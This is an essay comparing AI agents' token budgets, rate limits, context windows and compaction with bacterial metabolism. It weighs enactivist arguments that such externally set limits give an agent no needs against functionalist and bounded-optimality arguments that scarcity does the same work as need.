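# Token budgets, compute costs and context limits as analogues of metabolic need

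## Which resources limit a software agent, and why they are compared with metabolism

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Each pass uses limited resources. The model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, the company that serves it limits the number of requests per minute, and every request costs money.

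Organisms also run on finite supplies. Through metabolism, they take in matter and energy and use them to build, maintain and power themselves. The resemblance is more than a curiosity because of enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity of a self-maintaining system for which things matter because it can cease to exist. On that view, a program has no mind if nothing matters to it. If tokens or money did for an agent what food does for a bacterium, things might matter to the agent.

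### What an agent uses up

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an example in which a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it opens the file and its tests. On the third it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all pass. On the fourth it writes a one-line report without calling a tool, which ends the loop. The operator (the person or company that runs and pays for the agent) can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped this agent after it read the files but before it changed anything.

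Each turn uses tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one, and providers count and bill use in tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 in answer to a single request, while some older ones have a window of 200,000. The window has to hold the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results, and the reply itself with the reasoning that precedes it. The operator's program sends the whole history again with each request, so the window fills up as the agent works, rather than running down as money does. Accuracy and recall fall as the input grows, an effect that engineers call context rot.

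An agent's speed is also limited, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the ceilings for each customer tier. Each minute, an organisation on the lowest standard tier can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. The allowance refills continuously up to its maximum, so a program that reaches the limit waits and tries again. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on the three standard tiers. These limits apply to the whole organisation, so one agent's request can fail because the company's other agents have used up the allowance.

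The table gives the main limits on an agent that runs on Claude. The entries on cut-off replies follow Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, which lists the signals sent when a reply ends.

| What runs out | Who sets the limit | Is the model told? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for one request | The operator, up to the model's maximum | The stop signal goes to the operator's program | Truncation; the operator can raise the limit or ask the model to continue |
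| Room in the context window | The developer of the model | Some models get a running count; most newer ones do not | An error if the input is too long, a stop signal if the reply fills the window; compaction can avert both |
| Requests and tokens per minute | The provider; the operator can set lower limits | The figures go to the operator's program | An error, then a wait |
| Money per month | The provider; the operator can set a lower limit | The error goes to the operator's program | Requests fail until access resumes or someone raises the limit |
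| Turns or dollars for one run | The operator | The final result goes to the operator's program | The run ends with an error; the operator can resume the session |
| Tokens allotted to a task | The operator | Yes, by a countdown | The model should wrap up, but may overrun; a new user message brings a new allotment |

Most of these notices go to the operator's program, not the model. When the provider rejects a request because it came too soon, the model never receives it, and the wait doesn't appear in the conversation unless the program adds a note about it.

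Anthropic has changed whether it tells its models how much of the context window is left. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* presented a running count of the remaining tokens, introduced with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* compared a model without that count to a contestant in a cooking show who has no clock. Yet the current edition lists Claude Opus 4.7, every later Opus model and several other recent models as receiving no automatic count. An operator who wants one of these models to work within a set number of tokens has to give it a budget.

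Compaction deals with a full context window by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that the operator has to switch on. The server checks whether the input has passed a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. If it has, the model follows an instruction to summarize whatever would help it continue the task, such as the current state and next steps. The model then continues from that summary, and on later requests the server drops everything before it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version wherever it is available. In that version, the operator's program decides when to request the summary and can keep the latest turns word for word.

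Anthropic warns that a summary may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises operators to keep permanent rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, also offers compaction, but its server returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and is not meant for people to read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a cruder method, in which the server deletes old tool results by rule instead of summarising them. Anthropic reported that in a 100-turn web-search test, this deletion cut agents' token use by 84% and let them finish runs that would otherwise have failed for lack of room. This is the vendor's figure for its own product, though deleting text would be expected to reduce token use.

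### One budget in detail

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature, still in beta in late 2026, that lets an operator give Claude a token budget for a whole task. The budget covers everything involved in responding to one user message, including the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. While the model works, the server inserts a countdown of the remaining tokens into its input. The model is supposed to use this countdown to pace itself and finish in an orderly way, for instance by summarising its findings before the budget runs out.

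The documentation gives the example of a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. In the first request, the user asks the model to audit a code repository. The model reasons briefly and calls a command that lists the project's dependencies and checks them for known flaws. This uses 5,000 tokens and leaves about 95,000. The operator's program runs the command and sends back the history along with the command's 2,800 tokens of output. The model uses another 4,000 tokens to reason and to call a second command, which searches the source code for a potentially dangerous function. The second request therefore uses 6,800 tokens and leaves 88,200. The search returns 1,200 tokens and the model writes a report of 6,000, so the third request uses 7,200 tokens and leaves 81,000.

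The countdown deducts each piece of text once, when the model first writes or reads it. Over the three requests, the operator's program sent about 20,820 tokens. Much of this was repeated history, which was not deducted from the budget again. Billing, by contrast, counts repeated history as input each time, at a reduced price if the server has it in a cache. The countdown and the invoice can therefore differ greatly over a long task.

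The model can continue after its task budget reaches zero. Anthropic describes the budget as a soft hint, which the model may exceed when stopping partway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The enforced limit is a separate setting, max_tokens, which caps the output of each request. The server cuts off a reply when it reaches this limit. The two settings are independent. One sample request in the documentation sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a max_tokens of 128,000, so the enforced limit on one reply is twice the budget for the entire task.

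The 81,000 tokens left unused after the audit do not carry over. A new user message starts a fresh budget, even if it contains only the word "Continue" and is sent after the model has stopped because its budget ran out. However, according to the current documentation, the countdown for now still includes earlier turns that remain in the context window, so a second task in the same conversation may start with fewer tokens than the operator intended.

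Operators can also set the number of remaining tokens themselves. They need to do this when their own program has shortened the history, because the server then has no record of the tokens the model used on the deleted part. In the documentation's example, the program subtracts 45,000 used tokens from a total of 128,000 and reports the difference. If it reported nothing, the countdown would return to the full total. Compaction by the server during a task does not reset the countdown. Operators can raise or lower the total partway through a task, for example when the user expands the request.

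Anthropic advises operators to run a sample of tasks without a budget, record how many tokens each task uses, and start with a budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. The server rejects budgets below 20,000 tokens. The starting budget is therefore based on what the agent would have used anyway, and the operator adjusts it as they prefer.

### What metabolism does for a bacterium

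A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* takes in nutrients like glycerol and breaks them down. Some of the matter goes into new protein, membrane and DNA. The energy drives that construction, as well as the repair and transport that keep the cell intact. A cell must keep using energy even when it has stopped growing, and biologists call the rate at which it does so the maintenance rate.

*E. coli* cannot make its own food, and when the supply stops it has two sources left: what it has stored, and what it can recover from dead cells. These sources can maintain a cell for a time, according to *Analysis of proteome adaptation reveals a key role of the bacterial envelope*, a study of starvation in bacteria, but they eventually run out and the cell slowly deteriorates. *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation* puts a simple relation behind the death rate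 of a starving population:

death rate = maintenance rate ÷ recycling yield

The recycling yield is how much living cells get from the remains of dead ones. If the maintenance rate halves while the yield stays the same, cells die half as fast. In the experiments, bacteria that had grown slowly before the food ran out did survive longer, because their maintenance rate was lower. Most cells in a starved culture still die, but *Density-Dependent Recycling Promotes the Long-Term Survival of Bacterial Populations* reports that a small proportion can remain viable for months, plausibly by feeding on the others.

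The audit is similar in some ways, since the supply is finite, activity draws on it, and using it sparingly makes it last longer. *E. coli* can even lower its own maintenance rate, much as a model under a task budget is supposed to reduce its reasoning when the countdown gets low. The similarity is weaker when we compare what the resources are used for. A bacterium uses energy to maintain the machinery that consumes it, whereas the tokens in the audit went toward a security report and none went toward maintaining the model.

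Some species of bacteria form spores, which shut down nearly all activity and stay viable, so a halt in metabolism does not always mean death. This complicates the contrast between a starving cell and an agent that merely pauses.

### Three claims that the comparison runs together

People who compare token budgets to metabolism may be making any of several claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

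The most modest claim is that limits shape what an agent does, as hunger shapes what an animal does. An experimenter can test this by changing the countdown, keeping the task the same, and seeing whether the model searches less, reasons more briefly or stops sooner. The countdown need not be accurate. Since an operator can write the remaining figure, a model could receive a low number when plenty of money and computing capacity were available, and the claim would still hold if the model economised. Anthropic's comparison with a cooking show illustrates this claim, since a clock changes how contestants cook even though they don't need minutes to survive.

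A stronger claim is that limits function for an agent as need does for an organism. On this view, both make some actions worth the resources they use and others not, which gives the system a reason to put one thing before another. But a need is what a system requires to go on existing, while a ration is the amount someone allows it, and a task budget is a ration. Someone who defends the claim can admit this and reply that a limit's origin is irrelevant so long as it organises behaviour in the same way. The surplus in the audit example is a difficulty for this reply. A bacterium can use spare glycerol to grow and divide, but an agent that finishes with 81,000 tokens left has no use for them, because its task is over and the next message will bring a new allotment.

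Enactivists care most about the claim concerning existence, because they hold that a mind must be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without the support of the system they make up. To show that tokens or money make an agent precarious in this sense, one would have to identify what ceases to exist when they run out, and show that the agent's own activity had been sustaining it. Changes in behaviour cannot establish this, because a countdown may change everything a model does even though the server would let it run past zero. A monthly spend cap can also halt every agent in a company without any model receiving a warning that could change its behaviour.

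## The enactivist case that these limits are imposed from outside

Enactivists reject the comparison between a token budget and hunger because somebody else sets the token limit, and an agent that reaches it was never at risk of falling apart. A bacterium that runs out of food loses the means of holding itself together. This argument rests on an account of what it takes for anything to matter to a system, which philosophers and biologists worked out over about fifty years.

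### From needful freedom to autonomy

The philosopher Hans Jonas rejected the early cyberneticists' view that feedback is the basis of purposeful behaviour. A target-seeking torpedo detects a ship, steers towards it and corrects its course when the ship turns, but Jonas argued that this is not enough, because nothing in the torpedo has a stake in the outcome. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) quotes his contrast between a feedback mechanism, which exists whether it is running or at rest, and an organism, which "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

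Jonas traced the difference to metabolism. A cell continually replaces the matter it consists of, so it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it can never stop replacing them for long. Jonas called this combination of freedom and need "needful freedom". A robot has neither this freedom nor this need. Its identity lies in the present arrangement of its parts, and, as Froese and Ziemke observe, it is still the same robot after its power runs out.

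On their reading, Jonas's account has three parts. Metabolism separates a self from the rest of the world, that self is always at risk, and the risk makes some events good for it and others bad. The third part is the most ambitious, because it is supposed to explain where a norm can come from when no designer has set one.

This philosophical account contained little that a biologist could check. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a more exact one. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and also set it apart as a unit. In a cell, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting away.

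By the end of the decade Varela complained that people applied the word too loosely, even to social institutions. He therefore proposed a wider notion, autonomy, for systems that do not make their own parts chemically. An autonomous system's processes must depend on one another to continue existing, and together they must form a recognisable unit. Varela counted the nervous system and the immune system as autonomous and hinted that conversations might qualify. Software might qualify too, since the definition does not mention molecules.

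In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production is all or nothing, so the only norm it yields is that anything short of destruction is fine. Yet a hungry animal is worse off than a fed one long before it starves. Di Paolo used the idea of adaptivity to explain how conditions can be better or worse for a system that is still alive. He described the conditions a system can survive as a bounded region. A system is adaptive if, near the edge of that region, it can tell a drift towards the edge from a drift away from it, and can act to slow or reverse the dangerous one. It doesn't need an independent view of its surroundings to do this. It only has to register how hard it is working to compensate.

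Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) brought these ideas together and kept Varela's point that an autonomous system need not be a self-producing molecular system. Froese and Ziemke adapt a five-step chain from Thompson's work. Life is autonomy plus adaptivity. Autonomy gives rise to an identity. An identity that regulates itself has a world, meaning surroundings that affect whether it continues. Having such an identity and world is sense-making, and sense-making is cognition. The chain ties mind very closely to life, but a reader who rejects the last step can still accept the earlier ones.

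Most enactivists now use the definition in Di Paolo and Thompson's *The Enactive Approach*, which says that an autonomous system is operationally closed and precarious. They write that an investigator could find such a system by intervening on processes one at a time and recording what happens to the others. If she changes the setting on a thermostat, the room gets warmer or cooler but something still regulates its temperature. If she unplugs the air conditioning, regulation stops. Only the second kind of dependence, which they call an enabling relation, counts. She then draws an arrow from each process to every process that stops without it. A set of processes is operationally closed if each member has at least one arrow from another member and at least one arrow to another member.

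Such a system can still depend on things outside it, as a plant depends on a sun that does not need it. Closure is also easy to achieve. In some cellular automata, grids of cells that a computer updates by a fixed rule, each cell's resting state depends on the resting state of others, and that is enough to close the network. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, which means that a process in the network will stop or run down without the network's support. Closure does not guarantee this, because outside support can keep a process going after the network has gone. A precarious system has to "buy time" constantly against the decay of its own parts.

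Di Paolo and Thompson argue that a programmer can approximate precariousness, for example by making a parameter decay, but can never fully capture it, because in a truly autonomous system whatever carries out the decay is also perishable. A token countdown is such a parameter, and the server subtracts from it equally well whether 95,000 tokens remain or 500. Di Paolo and Thompson leave open whether a physical system other than an organism could be fully precarious in this sense, but they remark that a computer "does not typically work in this way".

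### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. *E. coli* moves in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards the source. One can describe all of this in terms of receptors and motors without mentioning why towards the sugar is the right direction.

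Enactivists explain this through the bacterium's metabolism. Sugar feeds the reactions that build its membrane, enzymes, receptors and motors, and a poison that damages the membrane undoes that work. So sugar is good for the bacterium and the poison is bad for it, without anyone assigning those values. The sugar has significance only in relation to a cell that has to keep rebuilding itself, since another species might be unable to use it. When the bacterium adjusts its swimming in response, enactivists say it is making sense of its surroundings, by which they mean that it regulates its dealings with the world according to what helps or threatens its survival.

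If this is right, the swimming should depend on the metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that it often does, although biologists assumed for decades that a bacterium would follow a gradient whether it was hungry or full. In some species, a chemical that excites the same sensors as a food but cannot be used as food does not attract the bacteria. If an experimenter blocks the metabolism of one attractant, they stop swimming towards that attractant but not the others. If another usable food is present, they stop swimming towards any of the attractants studied. In 2010 Matthew Egbert and colleagues built a simulation in which a simple metabolic cycle modulates movement. It reproduced several of these patterns, including movement away from substances that inhibit metabolism.

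This is good evidence that upkeep and steering are linked in those species, but much weaker evidence that anything matters to a bacterium. The simulated bacteria behave in the same ways, and Di Paolo and Thompson themselves insist that a model of an autonomous system is no more autonomous than a model of a river is wet. Some bacteria also lack the link, and will swim towards a look-alike chemical that they cannot use. An enactivist can still call that an error, because the standard is the cell's upkeep, not what its sensors detect.

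A bacterium and an agent on a budget can both err, but by different standards. Suppose an operator's program reports that 2,000 tokens are left when it could have reported 60,000, and the model cuts a security audit short. This is an error by the operator's standard, because the operator gets a less thorough report, but the model's own condition is no better or worse than if it had worked on. A bacterium that follows a false signal away from food has fewer resources to repair itself, whatever any observer hoped it would do.

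### Three kinds of fragility

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness, and illustrate all three with a glider in the Game of Life. They argue that each kind depends on which of a system's features are built into its definition and which emerge, because only what emerges can disintegrate for lack of upkeep.

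John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

In their plain sense, the three terms describe different facts about the glider. Systemic fragility means that the whole pattern can break up. If the cell at the glider's tip is deleted, the other four settle within three steps into a ring of six that never moves again. Processual fragility belongs to the parts. None of the glider's cells could carry on alone, because a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. Thermodynamic fragility is the tendency of physical structures to decay unless matter and energy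 keep flowing through them. The ordinary rules of the game barely allow for it. The grid needs no fuel, the rule never wears out, and on an empty grid a glider travels for ever without taking anything in. To see what thermodynamic fragility would mean for a glider, one has to imagine that the grid and the rule needed upkeep.

Beer and Di Paolo developed these distinctions for enactive theory, so applying them to a token budget extends them. In the case of systemic fragility, a hard limit can end an agent's run, as deleting a cell ends a glider. But the operator can usually resume the run, whereas the glider is gone unless somebody redraws it. A soft task budget does not end the run. Runs do collapse, often for reasons unrelated to the budget, such as an early mistake on which every later step builds. The run is therefore a whole that can fail, but the budget is only one of the things that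 can stop it, and seldom the most destructive.

The agent does better on processual fragility than one might expect, but its parts can work outside the network they form. The model calls a tool, the tool's output leads to the next call, and if either stops, so does the other. This looks like a small closed network, but tokens are not among its processes, because the loop uses them up without producing them. They are an outside condition, as the sun is for a plant. This would not count against the agent if the network were otherwise precarious, since plants depend on the sun and are still autonomous. However, the same model answers other customers' requests, and the search command works for anyone who types it, so neither is precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's test.

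Thermodynamic fragility is the weakest part of the analogy with metabolism. The servers need electricity and cooling whether or not the operator has set a budget, and a token budget measures text, which is only loosely related to energy use. If the power fails, the trained model remains on disk. Disks decay, but technicians repair them without any help from the model's computation.

Beer and Di Paolo's contrast between the hardwired and the emergent explains much of this. For a single run, the trained model, the tools, the program that runs the loop and the budget are all given in advance. Only the record of the conversation emerges during the run, and once written, it persists without any activity to preserve it.

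### Closure of constraints

The agent loop came rather close to meeting the definition of autonomy, and so do some things that nobody thinks have a mind. Water evaporates from the sea, condenses, falls as rain and runs back. Each stage enables the next and would stop without the others, so the water cycle seems to be both closed and precarious under a literal reading of the definition.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, regards this as a fault in the definition. She sympathises with the enactivists but argues that closure among precarious processes fails to capture how an organism's structure and its activity depend on each other. Her main example is the control centre for Britain's electricity network, which monitors millions of sensors and uses AI forecasts of demand to hold the grid at 400 kilovolts. When demand surges, it can have a power station in Snowdonia release water from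 a mountain reservoir. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it let the grid fail, it would stop once its backup generators ran out.

So the control centre depends on its own success, but Nave considers this dependence weak because the centre's copper wires and silicon transistors do not fall apart when the current stops. When the supply is restored, the centre resumes as before. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and only the activity they make possible can replace them. If the cell's supply is cut off for long enough, its structure disintegrates and renewed feeding does nothing. The cell therefore has a dependence "of existence upon activity", in addition to the dependence of activity on activity that it shares with the control centre.

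Her repair draws on work by the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. They define constraints as structures that channel a flow of matter or energy without being used up in the process. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Over a longer period, though, enzymes wear out, and something has to make new ones. A set of constraints is closed when each member depends on others in the set for its production or repair and helps produce or repair others in the set.

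In a bacterium, for example, proteins in the membrane let in sugar, and enzymes break it down to release energy. The energy drives the machinery that builds new membrane proteins, new enzymes and the motors with which the cell swims towards more sugar. The bacterium seeks energy in order to rebuild the structures that let it seek energy. Nave argues that only a system of this kind can truly have its own existence as the goal of its actions.

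Under this condition, an agent no longer comes close to qualifying. The structures that channel its activity are the trained model, the tool programs, the code of the loop and the hardware, and the security audit renewed none of them. A coding agent might rewrite the program that runs it or restart a crashed service, and so briefly maintain one of these constraints itself. But it would not maintain the others, and the program was not wearing away before the repair.

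Nave's contrast is less clean than the example suggests. Bacterial spores can revive after a long halt, much as the control centre does when the current returns, and transistors eventually corrode. The source of repairs therefore distinguishes the two better than the speed of decay. The bacterium built the spore through its own metabolism and repairs itself once revived, while the control centre relies on engineers both before and after the blackout. By this criterion, current software agents still belong with the control centre.

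### Robots and language models with borrowed norms

Enactivists applied these ideas to machines well before language models existed. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot, described by the researcher Domenico Parisi, with two inputs that are meant to encode hunger and thirst and that help determine what it does. Froese and Ziemke deny that this makes the robot want to drink. "Thirst" is the designer's label for a number, and its influence on behaviour only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated. A token countdown is the same type of input, though its label describes the number more accurately.

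Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed that a system is cognitive if what it senses triggers actions that keep it within some "viability constraint", and they imagined a robot on a table that must neither stand still nor fall off. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot now ceases to be cognitive as soon as it crosses the middle, though the crossing matters only to the experimenter, not to the robot. An operator who lowers a task budget from 128,000 tokens to 64,000 sets a similarly arbitrary limit. The model may behave differently because it reads a different number, but the lower budget doesn't change what the model can survive.

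For the limit to be the robot's own, Froese and Ziemke require that the system constitute its own identity through its activity, under conditions that tend to break it up, and that it regulate itself with respect to that identity. They hold that both are necessary for sense-making, but do not claim that together they are enough for an agent with intentions.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a similar test to language models. They take three conditions for agency from earlier work by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, and their example of a system that meets all three is a swimming bacterium. Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Normativity requires that the system's norms come from this self-maintenance. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be the source of its interactions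 with the world. A hospital patient does not meet this last condition while a nurse is turning them over.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT lacks individuality because people and equipment outside it keep it in existence. It is hard even to say what the individual would be. The candidates are the text passing through, the trained network that transforms it, and the hardware, whose existence does not depend on what runs on it or whether anything runs at all. On normativity, they say that ChatGPT operates without precariousness and does not set its own goals. During training, engineers adjust the model to reduce an error that they have defined, and that definition is external to anything the model does.

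They cite as a symptom that the model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it. This is less true now, since models trained to reason at length often correct a step unasked. But these models acquired their standard for correction in training rather than generating it from their own upkeep, so the verdict on normativity still holds.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more mixed judgement on interactional asymmetry. A bare chat model reacts to prompts. Once engineers add memory, planning and tools, the model writes much of its own next input, and they accept that this partly shifts the source of the interaction towards the model. A task budget bears on this condition, if on any, because it influences how long the model works before a person steps in. They do not think more initiative can make up for the missing individuality and normativity.

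They also do not tie norms to biochemistry. On their view, a person's habits sustain one another through use and form an identity with its own norms, which is how a philosopher can care about finishing a paper as well as about eating. They object to language models as engineers build them now, but say that a genuine digital agency might still be discovered.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach the same conclusion by considering language. They see conversation as a shared activity in which people can lose standing and relationships if it goes badly. "Nothing is risked by ChatGPT when it is prompted and generates text," they write, since it has no self-producing processes for its output to protect. They distinguish precariousness, the tendency of such processes towards dissolution, from precarity, a person's exposure to exploitation, injustice or injury. An agent that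 wastes its budget can add to the precarity of a freelancer who pays its bill, but this does not make the agent precarious.

Birhane and McGann illustrate what it means to have a stake with "algospeak", the substitute words that people coin to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "dead". People do this because they urgently need to discuss the subject. If language models were under any such pressure, Birhane and McGann suggest, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards topics of their own. This test is unreliable because a model trained to complete tasks may look for a way round an obstacle although nothing threatens it, and a system with something at stake might have no means of showing it. Their stronger argument is that language models lack self-production, which one can examine without interpreting the model's behaviour.

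### The argument in premises

Only part of the following case against token budgets appears in these works. The rest is inferred by applying their views to a resource they do not discuss.

1. Things can matter to a system only if the system is autonomous, that is, if its own activity sustains a closed network of processes that would otherwise run down. Di Paolo and Thompson assert this, and so do Froese and Ziemke. Nave asserts a stricter version in terms of constraints.
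2. A limit that someone sets from outside does not become a system's own norm merely because it enters the system's inputs and changes what the system does. Froese and Ziemke assert this about robots. Its extension to language models is inferred.
3. Language models do not sustain themselves in this way, and wrapping them in an agent loop does not change that. Barandiaran and Almendros assert both parts. Birhane and McGann assert the first.
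4. Token budgets, rate limits, spending caps and context windows are limits set from outside, and an agent that reaches one does not thereby lose any network of processes that its own activity was sustaining. This is inferred, from the definition of autonomy and from how the limits work.
5. Such limits therefore give an agent no needs and no norms of its own, however strongly they affect its behaviour. This is inferred from the premises above.
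6. Tightening the limits cannot make the agent precarious. This is inferred too. A smaller ration is still a ration.

The phrase "set from outside" in premise 4 supports the argument less than it appears to. A keeper decides how much a captive animal eats, but the hunger is still the animal's own. Bacteria did not choose how much heat their membranes tolerate; evolution set that limit. Where a limit comes from therefore cannot settle the matter. The argument depends on the second half of the premise, about what the agent's activity was keeping in existence. The context window also belongs on the list, even though it is a feature of the model and not a figure that an operator picks, because a full window leaves the model intact.

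Premises 3 and 4 are claims about particular systems, and engineers could falsify them. If somebody built an agent whose parts really degraded and whose own work replaced them, the argument would no longer apply to it. Premises 1 and 2 don't require the parts to be made of biological material.

A determined opponent will challenge premise 1. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that the link between precarious existence and a meaningful perspective does not follow by logical necessity. They recommend it because it makes a theory of life and mind more coherent. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise acknowledge that whether systems like ChatGPT are agents depends on the choice of theory. They find it difficult to deny that such systems are agents under functionalism, which identifies mental states by the part they play between input, output and other states. A functionalist can accept every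 fact about servers, files and budgets in premises 3 and 4 and still ask why a state that does everything hunger does must also keep a body alive.

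## The case that scarcity does the same work as need

On the functionalist view, metabolic need shapes cognition by putting it under pressure. A hungry animal cannot explore every option, so it has to choose among them and give up unproductive searches. Any binding limit would put a system under the same pressure, whether the scarce resource is glucose or tokens.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that deployed four research agents in late 2025 with no budget and no stopping condition. Two of the agents fell into a loop of requests for clarification that ran for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. An animal in a similarly pointless exchange would have grown hungry and left. A hard limit would also have ended the loop, but only by cutting the agents off. Under the functional view, the limit must also change which actions are worth taking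 while tokens remain.

### How a limit changes what is worth computing

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out how a limit can do this. They start from the classical ideal of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would run out of time long before it found the right move.

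They therefore ask which program is best for a given machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would achieve better results on average:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that machine M can run

Here E is the set of environments the agent may face, V is the expected value of running program l on M in those environments, and "argmax" means the program with the highest V. On a slow machine, the best program may be a crude one.

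One numerical example has three decision procedures. The first takes two seconds and yields a decision of quality 0.2, the second takes five seconds for 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds for 0.7. If the agent knows the deadline is six seconds away, it should run only the five-second procedure. If the deadline may fall at any moment within ten seconds, and the agent must then act on the best result it has, no order of procedures averages more than 0.25. If the agent knew each deadline in advance, it could choose the best procedure for the time available and average 0.37. An agent therefore does better when it knows how much time is left, which is one reason to compare a countdown with hunger.

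The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same principle to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose that researchers explain a mental shortcut by asking whether it strikes the best balance between the quality of a decision and the cost of reaching it:

best heuristic = argmax (expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used)

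Making one decision uses resources that are then unavailable for later ones. Suppose someone who wants to win at least $5 has to choose among seven gambles, and every payoff of the second is between $5.50 and $9.75. They can reasonably take it without looking at the remaining five. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people don't need to calculate any of this because they have usually already acquired the heuristic through evolution and learning.

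Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that the brain's limits are partly metabolic, but they allow researchers to model those limits more abstractly, for instance as a limit on processing speed. A functionalist will welcome this, because if limited time explains a mental shortcut as well as limited glucose does, the metabolism behind the limit seems to add nothing to the explanation.

That inference is too quick. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns against treating a method for building models as a claim about what people are like, and Lieder and Griffiths agree in their reply that the method's successes can show only that its assumption is useful. A model with an abstract cost may predict how long someone deliberates and still leave out whatever else metabolism does for a mind.

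### The remaining budget as part of the agent's state

Recent work on language-model agents offers a closer analogue to hunger because it treats the remaining budget as part of the agent's situation. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how many tool calls and output tokens the agent has left. After each step, the program subtracts what the step used, as the server does with a task budget.

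The agent answers questions that require several searches. It keeps a tree of partial lines of inquiry, and the language model scores each one by how close it seems to an answer. To decide which line to extend, the program raises each score to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget that remains, and picks a line with probability proportional to the result. Tool calls and tokens have separate budgets, and r is the smaller of the two remaining fractions.

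Suppose two lines have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the agent extends the better one about 67% of the time. This rises to 80% with half the budget left and 94% with a quarter left, so the agent explores widely when it has plenty of budget and increasingly favors the better line as the budget runs low.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions and report that it did better on a small budget than a standard method of running several attempts in parallel did on a budget four times as large. This is good evidence that an agent can gain from taking scarcity into account, but the language model doesn't have to feel any pressure, because the designers wrote the shift from exploring to committing into the selection rule.

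In other designs, the model itself has to respond to its budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that are trained to act on their initial and remaining budgets, which appear in the text of each observation. Whether models in ordinary use do anything similar is a separate, experimental question.

### Three subtasks and one budget

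For example, an agent with a limited token budget might have to audit some software. The operator values three subtasks. Reviewing the login code is worth 6 points and takes 5,000 tokens, checking the dependencies is worth 5 points and takes 4,000, and reviewing the log files is worth 2 points and takes 3,000. The agent gets no credit for a partly finished subtask.

| Tokens allotted | Best choice | Tokens used | Points | Value of 2,000 more tokens |
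|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Login code and log files | 8,000 | 8 | 3 points |
| 10,000 | Login code and dependencies | 9,000 | 11 | 2 points |
| 12,000 | All three | 12,000 | 13 | Nothing |

The token limit affects which subtasks are worth doing as well as how much work the agent can do. Reviewing the log files is worthwhile with 8,000 or 12,000 tokens but not with 10,000. The dependency check offers the most points per token, but with 8,000 tokens, starting with it would leave too little for the login code and earn only 7 points. The agent has to compare whole plans, because the value of each subtask depends on what else it could do with the same tokens.

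This supports the functional view as far as choosing and economising are concerned. Without a limit, the agent would have no reason to rank the subtasks. But at 12,000 tokens the limit no longer constrains the agent, so that reason disappears. The starting budget that Anthropic recommends would not constrain it on most tasks either.

If tokens instead had a price equivalent to one point per 1,000, the login code and the dependencies would each bring a net gain of one point, while the log files would bring a net loss of one. The agent should then skip the log files however many tokens it has. Russell and Subramanian draw the same distinction between a deadline, before which using time carries no penalty, and a penalty that grows as time passes. Metabolism is more like the growing penalty, since a body uses energy even when food is plentiful.

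### Hunger as distance from a set point

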